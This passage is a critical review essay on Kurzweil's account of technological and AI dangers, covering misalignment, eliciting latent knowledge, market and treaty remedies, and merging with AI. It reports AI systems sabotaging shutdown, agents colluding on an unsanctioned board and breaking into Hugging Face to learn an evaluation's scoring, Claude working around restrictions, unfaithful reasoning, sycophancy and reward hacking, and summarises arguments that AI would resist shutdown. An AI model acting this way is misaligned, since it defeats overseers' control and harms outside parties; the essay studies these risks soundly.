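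Defensive nanobots that replicate themselves, known as "blue goo", are themselves dangerous. Kurzweil's old friend Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, pointed out that they could attack the world they were meant to protect, as an autoimmune disease attacks the body. Kurzweil answers that nobody would give up their own immune system to avoid that risk. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because evolution refined the human immune system over many generations in which individuals with faulty versions died. There is only one biosphere in which to test blue goo, and Kurzweil himself says that trial and error is unacceptable when a mistake could end civilisation.

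Kurzweil raises another good objection in an imaginary conversation with Charles Darwin. Darwin observes that defensive nanobots seeded throughout the biosphere would look just like the first stage of the hidden attack, and that somebody could change their software. Kurzweil agrees that hacking is possible.

Safer designs would help prevent accidents. In a "broadcast architecture", nanobots don't carry the instructions for copying themselves and must get them from a secure central server. Kurzweil supports this design but admits that a determined attacker could get around it, as people have done with copy protection on music. He and Freitas both think gray goo is very unlikely to arise by accident, because it would take such careful engineering. The danger is therefore mainly deliberate attack, which safety rules are least able to prevent.

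### The dispute with Bill Joy and the 2005 chapter

Kurzweil gave Joy a manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in a bar at Lake Tahoe in 1998. Its account of self-replicating technologies alarmed Joy, who responded with an essay in Wired, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (2000). Joy argued that the only realistic choice was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous. Kurzweil (2000) published a rebuttal that October, arguing that these technologies were inevitable and needed ethical guidelines and oversight.

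By 2005, Kurzweil had three main arguments against giving up whole fields of research. Only a worldwide totalitarian government could enforce such a ban. Research would continue underground, leaving the most reckless people with expertise that defenders lacked, and patients would die waiting for treatments.

Joy and Kurzweil disagreed less than their debates suggested. Joy said he had never wanted a complete ban, and Kurzweil accepted "fine-grained relinquishment", such as a rule against machines that can replicate in the wild (with an exception for blue goo). In October 2005 they wrote a joint article in The New York Times against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* finds Kurzweil's position in the article inconsistent with his trust in open markets to make AI safe. The article does at least show that he thought some knowledge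 helps attackers more than defenders.

Scientists have since shown that they can agree to give up a narrow line of research. In December 2024 Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues warned in Science against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life and might escape immune defences. Some of these scientists had been working towards such organisms. This supports Joy's view that restraint is possible, though it is easier to give up something that doesn't exist yet and has few uses.

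Kurzweil's 2005 chapter on these dangers ran to more than 30 pages, compared with 20 in the new book. He was less confident about biology then, writing that defenders had to wait for regulators while terrorists did not, so "we cannot have the same confidence" about biology as about software. He wanted tens of billions of dollars a year for defences and random blood tests to catch new pathogens early. The LessWrong review *The Singularity Is Nearer by Ray Kurzweil* criticises the 2024 chapter for acknowledging the dangers without answering people who consider them grave, such as the biologist Kevin Esvelt on bioterrorism.

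### Whether defence keeps pace

Kurzweil's favourite evidence is the computer virus. Antivirus programs and security updates have mostly kept up with self-replicating software, which people once feared would make networks unusable. In the 2006 lecture he said that "Nobody has taken the Internet down for even a few seconds."

The internet has kept working since then, but the damage has been worse than he expected. In 2017 the WannaCry attack forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it exploited two months earlier, but many hospitals hadn't installed it. The month after WannaCry, the NotPetya attack caused an estimated $10 billion of damage.

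Software is also unusually easy to defend. A company can send a fix to millions of machines in hours at almost no cost, and the owner of an infected computer can wipe it and restore a backup. Human bodies can't be repaired in these ways. Kurzweil argues that lethal threats will provoke a much stronger response, and the response to Covid supports him, but the American vaccine programme alone cost more than $10 billion. He wrote in 2005 that a routine college laboratory could create a dangerous pathogen. If so, an attack costs far less than defence, and an attacker needs to succeed only once.

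AI may be making biological attacks easier. In 2025 Jasper Götting and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3 model on practical virology problems. It scored 44 percent, while expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions in their own specialities. That May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons.

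Laboratory work takes more than knowing the answers. In mid-2025 the research group Active Site gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks related to virology. Those with AI models were no more likely to complete the full set than those with only the internet, though they did somewhat better on most individual tasks. Today's models are much stronger, so we can infer little about the current risk from this result.

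DNA screening offers a more recent test of Kurzweil's argument. DNA manufacturers check orders for dangerous sequences. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software often missed them. Before publishing, they worked with the software's makers on a fix. The updated programs caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. Defence caught up, as Kurzweil would predict, but mainly because the people who found the weakness wanted to repair it. Screening also works only if the company receiving the order does it, and many countries don't require it.

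In 2005 Kurzweil expected nanobots to end people's vulnerability to engineered viruses during the 2020s. Nobody has built these nanobots, but the tools for engineering viruses already exist. In his lecture, Kurzweil said nanobots would protect people from viruses, and AI would then protect them from nanobots. Each step leaves people exposed if the threat arrives before its remedy, and he could not name a technology that would protect them from a hostile intelligence greater than their own.

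## What the book says about dangerous AI

In the chapter "Peril", Kurzweil divides the dangers of superintelligent AI into misuse, outer misalignment and inner misalignment, according to the Cato Institute's review. The danger in misuse comes from what people want, in outer misalignment from the goal they give the AI, and in inner misalignment from what the AI learns in training. Kurzweil then discusses remedies, most of them political or social.

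### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse happens when an AI works as its operators intend and they intend harm. In the essay he adapted from the book for TIME, Kurzweil gives the example of a drone that delivers medicine to a hospital in the rainy season and could later carry an explosive to the same hospital. Making the drone more obedient wouldn't help, because it obeys its operators in both cases.

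Outer misalignment is a mismatch between what the designers want and the goal they give the AI. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe a system that researchers trained to win a boat race in a video game. The researchers rewarded it for scoring points, which seemed a reasonable stand-in for winning, but it learned to steer in circles collecting points without trying to win.

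In inner misalignment, the designers choose the right goal but the AI learns something else that worked equally well in training. In 2022 Rohin Shah and colleagues trained a system to collect virtual apples and avoid attacks by monsters. It learned to pick up shields for protection, but kept collecting them in places with no monsters, where they were useless.

Let U be what the designers want, R the reward they use, and G the goal that the trained system pursues. Outer misalignment means R ≠ U, and inner misalignment means G ≠ R. Training pushes G towards R only in the situations that come up during training, so G and R may still differ elsewhere even if the system scores perfectly. A perfect score also doesn't prove that R matches U, because the score is based on R.

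Real cases can mix these categories. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, cites Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay as an early example of misalignment. Tay learned from its conversations, and within 24 hours of its 2016 launch, internet trolls had taught it to post hateful messages. The trolls misused Tay, but Microsoft had also built a system that would learn whatever people taught it.

A remedy for one danger can make another worse. For example, progress on alignment could help terrorists, who would also prefer an AI that reliably follows instructions.

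### The Asilomar principles

Kurzweil puts some of his hope in the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 that came out of a 2017 conference he attended in California. He highlights four of them.

- Principle 7, on failures: "If an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to ascertain why."
- Principle 8, on courts: an AI involved in a judicial decision should provide "a satisfactory explanation auditable by a competent human authority."
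- Principle 18, on weapons: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided."
- Principle 23, on who should benefit: developers should build superintelligence only to serve "widely shared ethical ideals" and to help everyone, not a single country or organisation.

Kurzweil says that the promises leading technology companies made to the White House in July 2023 closely reflect principles 7 and 8, and that President Biden's executive order on AI later that year does too. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

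The conference took its inspiration from a 1975 meeting at Asilomar, where biologists agreed on safety guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms. The following year, the US National Institutes of Health issued rules for the laboratories it funded, based on those guidelines. The AI principles have no such backing. Private companies do most of the leading AI research, and they can ignore a principle they have endorsed without losing a grant. Even a willing company would find Principle 7 hard to follow, because nobody can yet fully explain why a large neural network behaves as it does.

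### Explanations and eliciting latent knowledge

In a passage on Goodreads, Kurzweil warns that neural networks tend to become a "black box" that gives the right answer but can't explain how. He expects people to demand the reasoning behind decisions in areas such as medical treatment and law enforcement. But he thinks explanations will eventually stop being enough. He writes in TIME that if a Go program far better than any human explained its strategy, even the world's best player wouldn't entirely grasp it.

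Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. A computer can verify a mathematical proof that is too long for anyone to read, and players can see who won a game of Go. But no one can check an AI's advice on how to run an economy this way, at least until the results come in years later. Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that people would also struggle to give sensible instructions to an AI far more intelligent than they are.

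An explanation can also be easy to follow but misleading. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions, then checked whether the models' written reasoning mentioned the hints. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 percent of the time.

Kurzweil considers "eliciting latent knowledge" a promising line of research on this problem. It aims to make an AI report all the relevant information it has, instead of what it predicts people want to hear. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu used an imaginary vault to explain the difficulty in a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

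1. An AI guards a diamond. One part of it, the predictor, learns to forecast what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions.
2. A thief could take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. To forecast the picture correctly, a good predictor might have to keep track of the theft internally.
3. The developers train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases where they know the answer.
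4. Two very different reporters would get perfect marks. One translates what the predictor knows. The other works out what a person watching the camera would believe, and gives that as its answer.

Let k be the answer that matches the predictor's knowledge and h the answer a person would give. People can label only what they understand, so k = h in every training example. An honest reporter, which gives k, and a reporter that gives h therefore disagree only where k ≠ h, which is where people most need the honest one. Adding more examples of the same kind doesn't help distinguish them.

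The three researchers therefore looked for another way to make training favour the honest reporter, such as penalising complexity, on the theory that simulating a human viewer is complicated. They tried to imagine a case where each proposal would fail, and found one every time.

Experimental results have been better than this worst case. In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. They also trained a simple statistical probe to find the correct answer in the models' internal activity. Their best method recovered 89 percent of the gap in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75 percent when the questions were harder than those used to train the probe. This supports Kurzweil's view that the research is promising, but Mallen's team knew all the right answers, and people questioning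 a superintelligent AI often wouldn't.

### The argument from the market

Kurzweil offers another "hopeful argument", based on the free market. It needs five steps, of which he leaves the third and fifth unstated.

1. People will create human-level AI to solve real human problems.
2. Each step towards superintelligence has to win acceptance in the market.
3. Buyers accept AI that benefits people and reject AI that harms them.
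4. Developers therefore have strong incentives to make AI beneficial.
5. These incentives are strong enough to make superintelligence safe.

The incentives in the fourth step are real. In 2022 OpenAI used people's ratings to train versions of its GPT-3 model to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The technique came from alignment research but also produced a better product, and other companies soon adopted it.

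But buyers also reward AI for pleasing them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company later said that using thumbs-up ratings from users in training had probably contributed. So many people complained that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The market helped cause this fault, but it also helped fix it because millions of users could see the problem.

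Market pressure works less well when the harm falls on someone else. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). Hugging Face hadn't chosen to take part. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026).

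Lawsuits can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, but only up to what the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $500 billion can earn an extra $10 billion by skipping six months of tests, but skipping them adds a 1 percent chance of a disaster that costs the world $5 trillion.

Expected loss to the company: 0.01 × $500 billion = $5 billion

Expected loss to the world: 0.01 × $5 trillion = $50 billion

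A company that cares only about profit skips the tests, even though the expected damage is five times what it earns.

Bales and colleagues consider a similar argument, that companies will invest in safety because a catastrophe would be bad for business. They find this reasonable in principle but doubt it's easy to put into practice. Developers can't prevent behaviour they don't foresee, and an AI might appear safe during development but become dangerous after release.

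The second step is also weaker than it was. A company can use its most capable model internally, to write code and help design the next one, before offering it to customers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so while taking a test, before any buyer had a chance to reject them. Kurzweil expects AI to take over its own development, so more of the important steps towards superintelligence would happen out of customers' sight.

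Kurzweil himself undermines the fifth step. He thinks military powers will have strong incentives to race for superintelligence because it could bring a decisive advantage in war and enormous economic benefits, and he concedes that a race makes them more likely to neglect alignment. Joshua Huminski, in a 2024 review for the Diplomatic Courier, mocks Kurzweil for dismissing the harms of innovation, including his faith that "The market will punish bad actors." Huminski's criticism of the market argument is fair, but Kurzweil's account of the arms race shows that he doesn't rely on markets alone.

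### Government agreements and autonomous weapons

Kurzweil thinks it is very difficult to usefully restrict any fundamental AI capability because the idea of general intelligence is so broad. He is more encouraged by signs that governments take the problem seriously. In the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries pledged to prioritize safe AI development. In 2024, the European Union passed its AI Act and the United Nations adopted a resolution on trustworthy AI.

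The AI Act is legally binding, unlike the declaration and the resolution, but the EU has postponed the act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Kurzweil expects early regulation to contain mistakes and says the key question is how quickly policymakers can learn.

It is hard for rivals to agree to limit autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without direct human intervention. Kurzweil thinks that people facing an enemy's AI-controlled war machines would want an even more intelligent defence, not for their own side to respect a ban, and that this is the main reason the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has made little headway. By 2024 China was the only major military power to have endorsed the campaign, and it later clarified that it wanted to ban the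 use of such weapons but not their development. According to the Cato Institute's review, Kurzweil also notes that the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel have not taken a separate pledge against developing autonomous weapons.

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gains by building the weapons whatever the other does, but both might be safer if neither had them. Treaties can sometimes get both sides to hold back. In 1995 governments agreed on a UN protocol banning laser weapons designed to blind people, before armies had deployed them widely. Limits on autonomy are harder to enforce, because a software change may be enough to let a drone strike without human approval.

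Kurzweil's question also makes it sound as if a ban must cover all autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed banning those that are unpredictable or that target people, and regulating the rest. Under rules like these, a country could still use autonomous systems to shoot down missiles and drones.

In November 2026, after thirteen years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026), experts have two years to write a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. DefenseScoop reports in *Internal Pentagon memo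 sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (December 2026) that the Pentagon is setting up the command and wants it operating by October 2027. Kurzweil's doubts about a ban still look justified, although governments have agreed to write rules.

### Better institutions and wider access

Kurzweil says the most important approach to AI safety is to protect and improve human governance and social institutions. He argues that the advance of ethical ideals has greatly reduced violence in recent centuries and decades, and that continuing it is the best way to avoid destructive conflict. The slow pace of governance is a problem for this approach. Governments spent thirteen years discussing autonomous weapons, and at Kurzweil's rate of one doubling every sixteen months, the computing power that a dollar buys would grow about 860-fold in that time.

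Huminski objects that if AI changes society as fast as Kurzweil predicts, politics won't have time to adapt. Progress over centuries is weak evidence of what institutions can do in the sixteen years between 2029 and 2045. The Cato reviewer worries that governments will use AI to watch and censor their own people. Making a government more capable doesn't remove this danger unless citizens can also hold it to account.

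Kurzweil also wants to distribute the powers of AI broadly, "so that its effects reflect the values of humanity as a whole." This could prevent one company or state from dominating the rest. But David Honigmann, reviewing the book in The Spectator, thinks the optimistic case fails here, and calls Kurzweil "a master of all sciences except politics." In the TIME essay, Kurzweil doesn't explain how to persuade the companies and governments that control the most powerful systems to share them.

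Wider access also gives more people the chance to misuse AI. If each of N people has an independent probability p of using it for a catastrophic attack, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For a million people with a one-in-a-million chance each, this is about 63 percent. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is the raw power it confers and the way it makes dangerous technologies easier to create, whether or not an AI escapes control.

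Kurzweil could reply that most people would use the same power for defence, but that helps only if defence keeps up with attack. Sharing AI widely also doesn't correct misalignment, because every copy of a faulty model has the same fault.

### The argument Kurzweil leaves out

The LessWrong reviewer who faulted "Peril" for leaving out Kevin Esvelt on bioterrorism also criticized its discussion of AI for leaving out Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014).

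Bales and colleagues explain the two claims that Bostrom's case rests on. According to the orthogonality thesis, an AI of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, so a very intelligent AI wouldn't necessarily care about people. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some subgoals are useful for a wide variety of final goals. An AI designed to prove theorems, for example, could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers, and it couldn't prove anything after someone switched it off. So it would have reasons to acquire resources and resist being shut down, even without any hostility towards people.

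A superintelligent AI might gain power because it could outwit people or because there were very many copies of it. People might also hand it power, for instance by letting it control military drones. It could then compete with people for resources or disable them so they couldn't interfere. Developers might release such an AI anyway, under pressure from competitors or because it had appeared safe in tests.

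In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke a version of this argument into six premises and estimated the probability that each would be true by 2070, given the earlier ones.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI agents that make plans, at a reasonable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% |
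| Some misaligned agents seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Since Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029, he would presumably put the first premise near 100 percent, which alone would raise the original total to about 8 percent. To conclude that the risk is very low, he would have to argue that one of the other premises is unlikely.

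The reviewer's complaint is partly fair. Kurzweil includes inner misalignment as one of his three categories of AI danger, and he covers both Good's intelligence explosion and "foom", which Yudkowsky debated with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. But the TIME essay mentions neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom, and Kurzweil doesn't explain there why a capable AI might resist correction. Most of his remedies assume that people will still be able to apply them.

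The book's closing dialogue comes closer to this argument. In it, Kurzweil talks with Cassandra, the prophet of Greek myth whom nobody believed. According to *Ray Kurzweil's New Book* (Losey, 2024), Cassandra predicts that AI may find humans too slow to deal with and decide to do everything itself. Kurzweil answers that fully immersive virtual reality could let people keep up until nanobots speed up their brains. His answer deals with slow communication, but an AI with the wrong goals would have a reason to act alone even if people could communicate with it instantly.

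Losey concedes that critics could fairly fault the book for not going deeper into the dangers, but defends Kurzweil by arguing that many others already discuss them. A better defence is that Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's argument is disputed at nearly every step. Goertzel (2015), reviewing Bostrom's ideas at length, points out that safety depends on the goals AI systems actually end up with, not on the full range of possible goals. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a truly general intelligence would reflect on its goals and might change them. Bales and colleagues reply that people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without reflecting on their goals in this way.

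Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the warning in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *More Was Possible*, a review in Asterisk, objects that the book assumes the danger will come from a single superintelligent AI that no other system can monitor or counter, and barely explains how such an AI would come about. Bales and colleagues recommend treating arguments for catastrophe as attempts to show that it is plausible rather than very likely.

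This defence of a short discussion would better suit an author who rejected one of the most disputed assumptions behind Yudkowsky's warning, that AI will take over its own development and research will accelerate sharply as a result. Kurzweil accepts that assumption, so he owes readers an explanation of why he reaches such a different conclusion.

### Misalignment in 2025 and 2026

Experiments and incidents since the book's publication have made the argument less abstract. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and still did so in 7 when the researchers told it to allow the shutdown.

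Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, because they required the models both to finish the task and to accept the shutdown. In their own tests, the sabotage disappeared when they made clear that the shutdown took priority. Palisade later found that some models, including Grok 4, sometimes interfered even when explicitly told not to. Ambiguity therefore explains part of the behaviour but probably not all of it.

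The attack on Hugging Face was more serious. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated, communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the evaluation. This resembles instrumental convergence on a small scale, since knowing how the evaluation was scored would help with almost any task in it. The agents broke into another company's systems without needing a goal of attacking anyone.

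In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Other evidence supports Kurzweil's hope that AI will help people deal with the threats it creates. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

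AI does worse when it has to judge which safety research is valuable. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), and none did clearly better than guessing.

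Automated researchers can try thousands of fixes for a failure that people know how to measure. But they have no score to improve when an AI hides what it knows, like the dishonest reporter in the vault example.

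## Whether merging with AI would solve the problem of controlling it

Kurzweil is also optimistic because he thinks people will become part AI, which would leave no separate AI for them to lose control to. In a 2024 Guardian interview that PC Gamer quotes, he said it wouldn't be people against AI, because "AI is going inside ourselves." This reason for optimism doesn't depend on regulators, markets or better ways of questioning a machine.

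### The argument, and what readers add to it

The argument is scattered across the book, his essays and his interviews. In order, it goes like this.

1. People build AI within a human economy, to solve human problems.
2. AI will therefore reflect human values.
3. In the 2030s people will connect their brains to AI and do part of their thinking with it.
4. AI will then be an extension of people.
5. People will therefore have no rival to fear.

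Kurzweil doesn't claim that merging with AI would make alignment unnecessary. In la Repubblica's interview *Today everyone talks about AI* (2024), he rejects the idea that AI will overtake people, but when asked how to prepare, he says to develop AI in line with human values. The New Republic describes his career as an attempt to correct the popular image of AI as a hostile outsider, like HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the film *2001*. That is a fair summary of his hopes, but AI could still be dangerous after merging with people.

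The claim that AI will be "us" also has two meanings. In TIME, Kurzweil says AI will reflect human values because it comes out of a deeply integrated economy, so that "in an important sense it will *be* us." In this sense, the claim was already true in 2024, before anyone had merged with AI. Kurzweil still makes this point in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), where he says AI "did not come from Mars".

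Coming from Earth doesn't guarantee that an AI will behave well, since humans have fought on both sides of every war. The New Republic recalls the historian Lewis Mumford's warning that intelligent machines would bear the stamp of the human mind, "partly rational, partly cretinous, partly demonic." The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face were also products of the human economy.

In the second, literal sense, merging means that AI will be part of each person's mind. This could affect how well people can control AI, but only after the merger has happened.

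### Musk and Altman

Fear led both Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to argue for merging with AI. *Inside the race to put computers in the human brain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Musk as saying in 2017, the year after he founded Neuralink, that people would have to connect their brains to technology to keep up with AI, or end up "effectively useless, or like a pet." In a 2016 interview with Altman for the start-up investor Y Combinator, Musk had gone further, arguing that making such a link available to anyone who wanted one would solve the control problem, because people would collectively be the AI.

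Altman argues in *The Merge* (2017) that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will fight, so he considers a merger "probably our best-case scenario." He wants "one team" whose members all care about one another's well-being. But merging wouldn't make them care. Altman's definition of merging includes becoming very close friends with a chatbot, and the person can still want something different from the chatbot.

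Companies now developing the technology tend to give a less dramatic reason for it. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says brain interfaces will give people a natural way to interact with AI. OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, a brain-interface company that Altman co-founded, in January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) puts the funding round at about $250 million. Kurzweil also has a stake in the field. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that he became an adviser to the brain-interface start-up Subsense in September.

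### The years between 2029 and 2045

In his summary of the book, Kurzweil says AI will reach the human level by 2029 and "immediately soar past" it, years before the first brain nanobots. The table lists his dates alongside the growth in computing per dollar, at one doubling every sixteen months.

| Year | Computing per dollar, compared with 2029 | Main link between people and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 1 | Phones and computers |
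| 2034 | 13 times | Simple brain–computer interfaces |
| 2038 | 108 times | First nanobots |
| 2045 | 4,096 times | Full merger |

The money needed to run one human-level AI in 2029 would be enough to run about a hundred by the time the first nanobots arrived, even if nobody improved the software, while people who hadn't merged with AI would still have the same brains.

The implants of 2026 don't suggest the gap will be shorter. Forlini reports that about 26 people have Neuralink's device and 15 have Synchron's. Chad Bouton, who runs another company in the field, thinks American regulators might approve an implant for sale in three or four years, about when Kurzweil expects human-level AI. People in the industry expect merging minds with machines to take decades. Altman seems to expect a slow process too. TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes his 2025 remark that "the merge happens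 slowly." He meant this to be reassuring, but a slow merger is a problem if the AI improves quickly.

Suppose that once human-level AI exists, it has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and that a full merger would remove this risk completely. The chance of a catastrophe before 2045 would be

1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 15 percent

If the merger came in 2085, roughly when implants would reach a million neurons at their historical pace, the chance would be 43 percent. The 1 percent is only illustrative, but whatever the true figure is, people will need some other protection until the merger.

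The plan is also circular, because Kurzweil expects superhuman AI to help design the interfaces. People with unenhanced brains would have to decide whether to trust that AI's designs before putting them into billions of brains. A misaligned AI could exploit the interfaces, and if people already had good grounds to trust the AI, they would have solved most of the control problem without merging.

When la Repubblica asked Kurzweil why his two dates are so far apart, he said that the biotechnology revolution would mature between them and that nanotechnology would then connect brains to the cloud. This explains what people would be doing in those years, but not how they would keep control of AI. For that, he has to rely on the institutions and alignment research he recommends in "Peril".

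Sam Altman said on a podcast released on December 6 that governments will need to limit how intelligent AI gets relative to people, so that people can still understand it and predict what will happen (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). He was not very confident that nothing would go wrong if a company let AI improve itself without limits. But he didn't think the limit had to last forever, "because I think people will get smarter."

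This limit deals with the gap more directly than anything Kurzweil proposes, but he thinks restrictions of this kind are very difficult. Governments would have to agree on how to measure intelligence and then enforce the limit against companies like Altman's. If people got smarter only as fast as implants have improved, the limit would have to hold for most of the century.

### Phones as a first stage

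Kurzweil could reply that the merger is gradual. In his 2013 interview with Fortune, he said people already have "brain extenders", though most aren't physically connected. By this account, the merger began years ago and will become closer through the 2030s.

He has a point. A person working with a good AI model can check another model's code or search thousands of pages of its output, which helps with supervision and needs no implant. Kurzweil also says that a Go program is too complex for the world's best player to understand, but he makes an exception for players with "a cybernetic enhancement", so an enhanced person might understand more. Helping people supervise AI may be the most useful thing partial merging could do for safety, provided the helping AI is itself trustworthy.

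Phones also provide evidence against Kurzweil, because they suggest that people can become very closely tied to a technology without gaining any control over it. Much of the evidence comes from Altman's 2017 essay. Altman agreed that the merge had begun, but he described it as something happening to people. He wrote that phones tell us what to do, social media feeds determine how we feel, and the algorithms optimize for their creators' goals in ways no human could have worked out. He also admitted that he had been "extremely addicted" to the internet before he made an effort to stop.

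Émile Torres, a philosopher who opposes merging with AI, sees the merger already beginning in students who leave their thinking to chatbots. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026) describes asking a class of 350 whether they knew a classmate who had used AI to generate an entire assignment. Two-thirds raised their hands. This is weak evidence of how common the practice was, since many students could have been thinking of the same classmate. Torres argues that suddenly losing the AI might feel to such students like a reversible form of brain damage, and people who depend on a system that much will find it hard to switch off.

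A closer link between brain and AI could make the AI's mistakes, or deliberate manipulation, harder to catch. A phone user can read an answer, doubt it and put the phone away. Kurzweil told la Repubblica that with a brain link the answer will appear in the mind "as if it were part of you", and that you won't notice your brain asking. He presents this as a convenience, but leading AI models still often guess when they lack the information, and a wrong guess that arrived this way would feel like the user's own belief.

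### Where the decisions would be made

Kurzweil himself raises the main difficulty. In TIME he predicts that the nonbiological part of people's thinking will grow exponentially while the biological part stays the same, so that by the late 2030s thinking will be largely nonbiological. He asks where "the human decision-making" will be then. He doesn't answer the question, but uses it to argue that the line between humans and AI is too unstable to rely on, and that people should concentrate on making AI safe and aligned with human well-being.

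By Kurzweil's figures, the biological part of a merged mind would be much smaller than the cloud part. If the cloud part has N times the capacity of the biological part, the biological share of the whole is 1/(N + 1), or about 0.1 percent when N is a thousand and about 0.0001 percent when N is a million.

A small part of the brain can still direct a larger one. The hypothalamus makes up about 0.3 percent of the brain's weight, yet it drives hunger and thirst, and the much larger cortex puts a good deal of effort into satisfying them. Musk argued similarly on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2019, suggesting that a digital layer might serve the cortex as the cortex serves the brain's older emotional regions. But the cortex and those older regions evolved together in bodies whose parts survived or died together, whereas an AI company would be adding its layer to a brain that had finished developing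 without it.

Consider what happens when the biological part and the cloud part want different things.

- **The biological part always wins.** Then someone has found a way to make a far more intelligent system obey a less intelligent one. The same method should work on an AI in a data centre with no link to anybody's brain.
- **The cloud part wins.** Then the AI is in control, and it has a human body to act through.
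- **They never disagree.** Then someone has aligned the cloud part.

In the first and third cases, work on control or alignment keeps people safe, and the connection to the brain doesn't make them any safer. Taken literally, "it will be us" therefore supports Kurzweil's fifth step only if he assumes that the added part will share the person's values.

That assumption is more reasonable for one version of the merger. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom discusses "augmentation", which means starting with a mind that already has acceptable motives and making it more intelligent, instead of trying to give good motives to a new machine. Kurzweil's original design, with simulated neocortical modules in the cloud, comes close to this. Blank modules would learn from the person they were attached to and might take on that person's values, whereas a language model that a company had trained beforehand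 would already have its own tendencies.

Bostrom also warned that enhancement might corrupt the motives it was supposed to preserve. The philosopher Susan Schneider raises a more basic doubt in a Nautilus article quoted by Fortune. After too many changes, she writes, "the person who remains may not even be you", and people who enhance themselves may unknowingly end their own lives. If she is right, people who consent to a merger could be replaced as thoroughly as they would be by a hostile AI.

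Kurzweil expects the opposite. In a passage that The New Republic quotes, he says that once people have backed up their brains on a digital substrate, "our behaviors can align with our values." Someone who wants to quit gambling might well welcome that, but it would not improve the values themselves. In TIME, he concedes that the new methods will enhance people's intelligence "regardless of our values," so a dictator who merged with AI would also become more capable.

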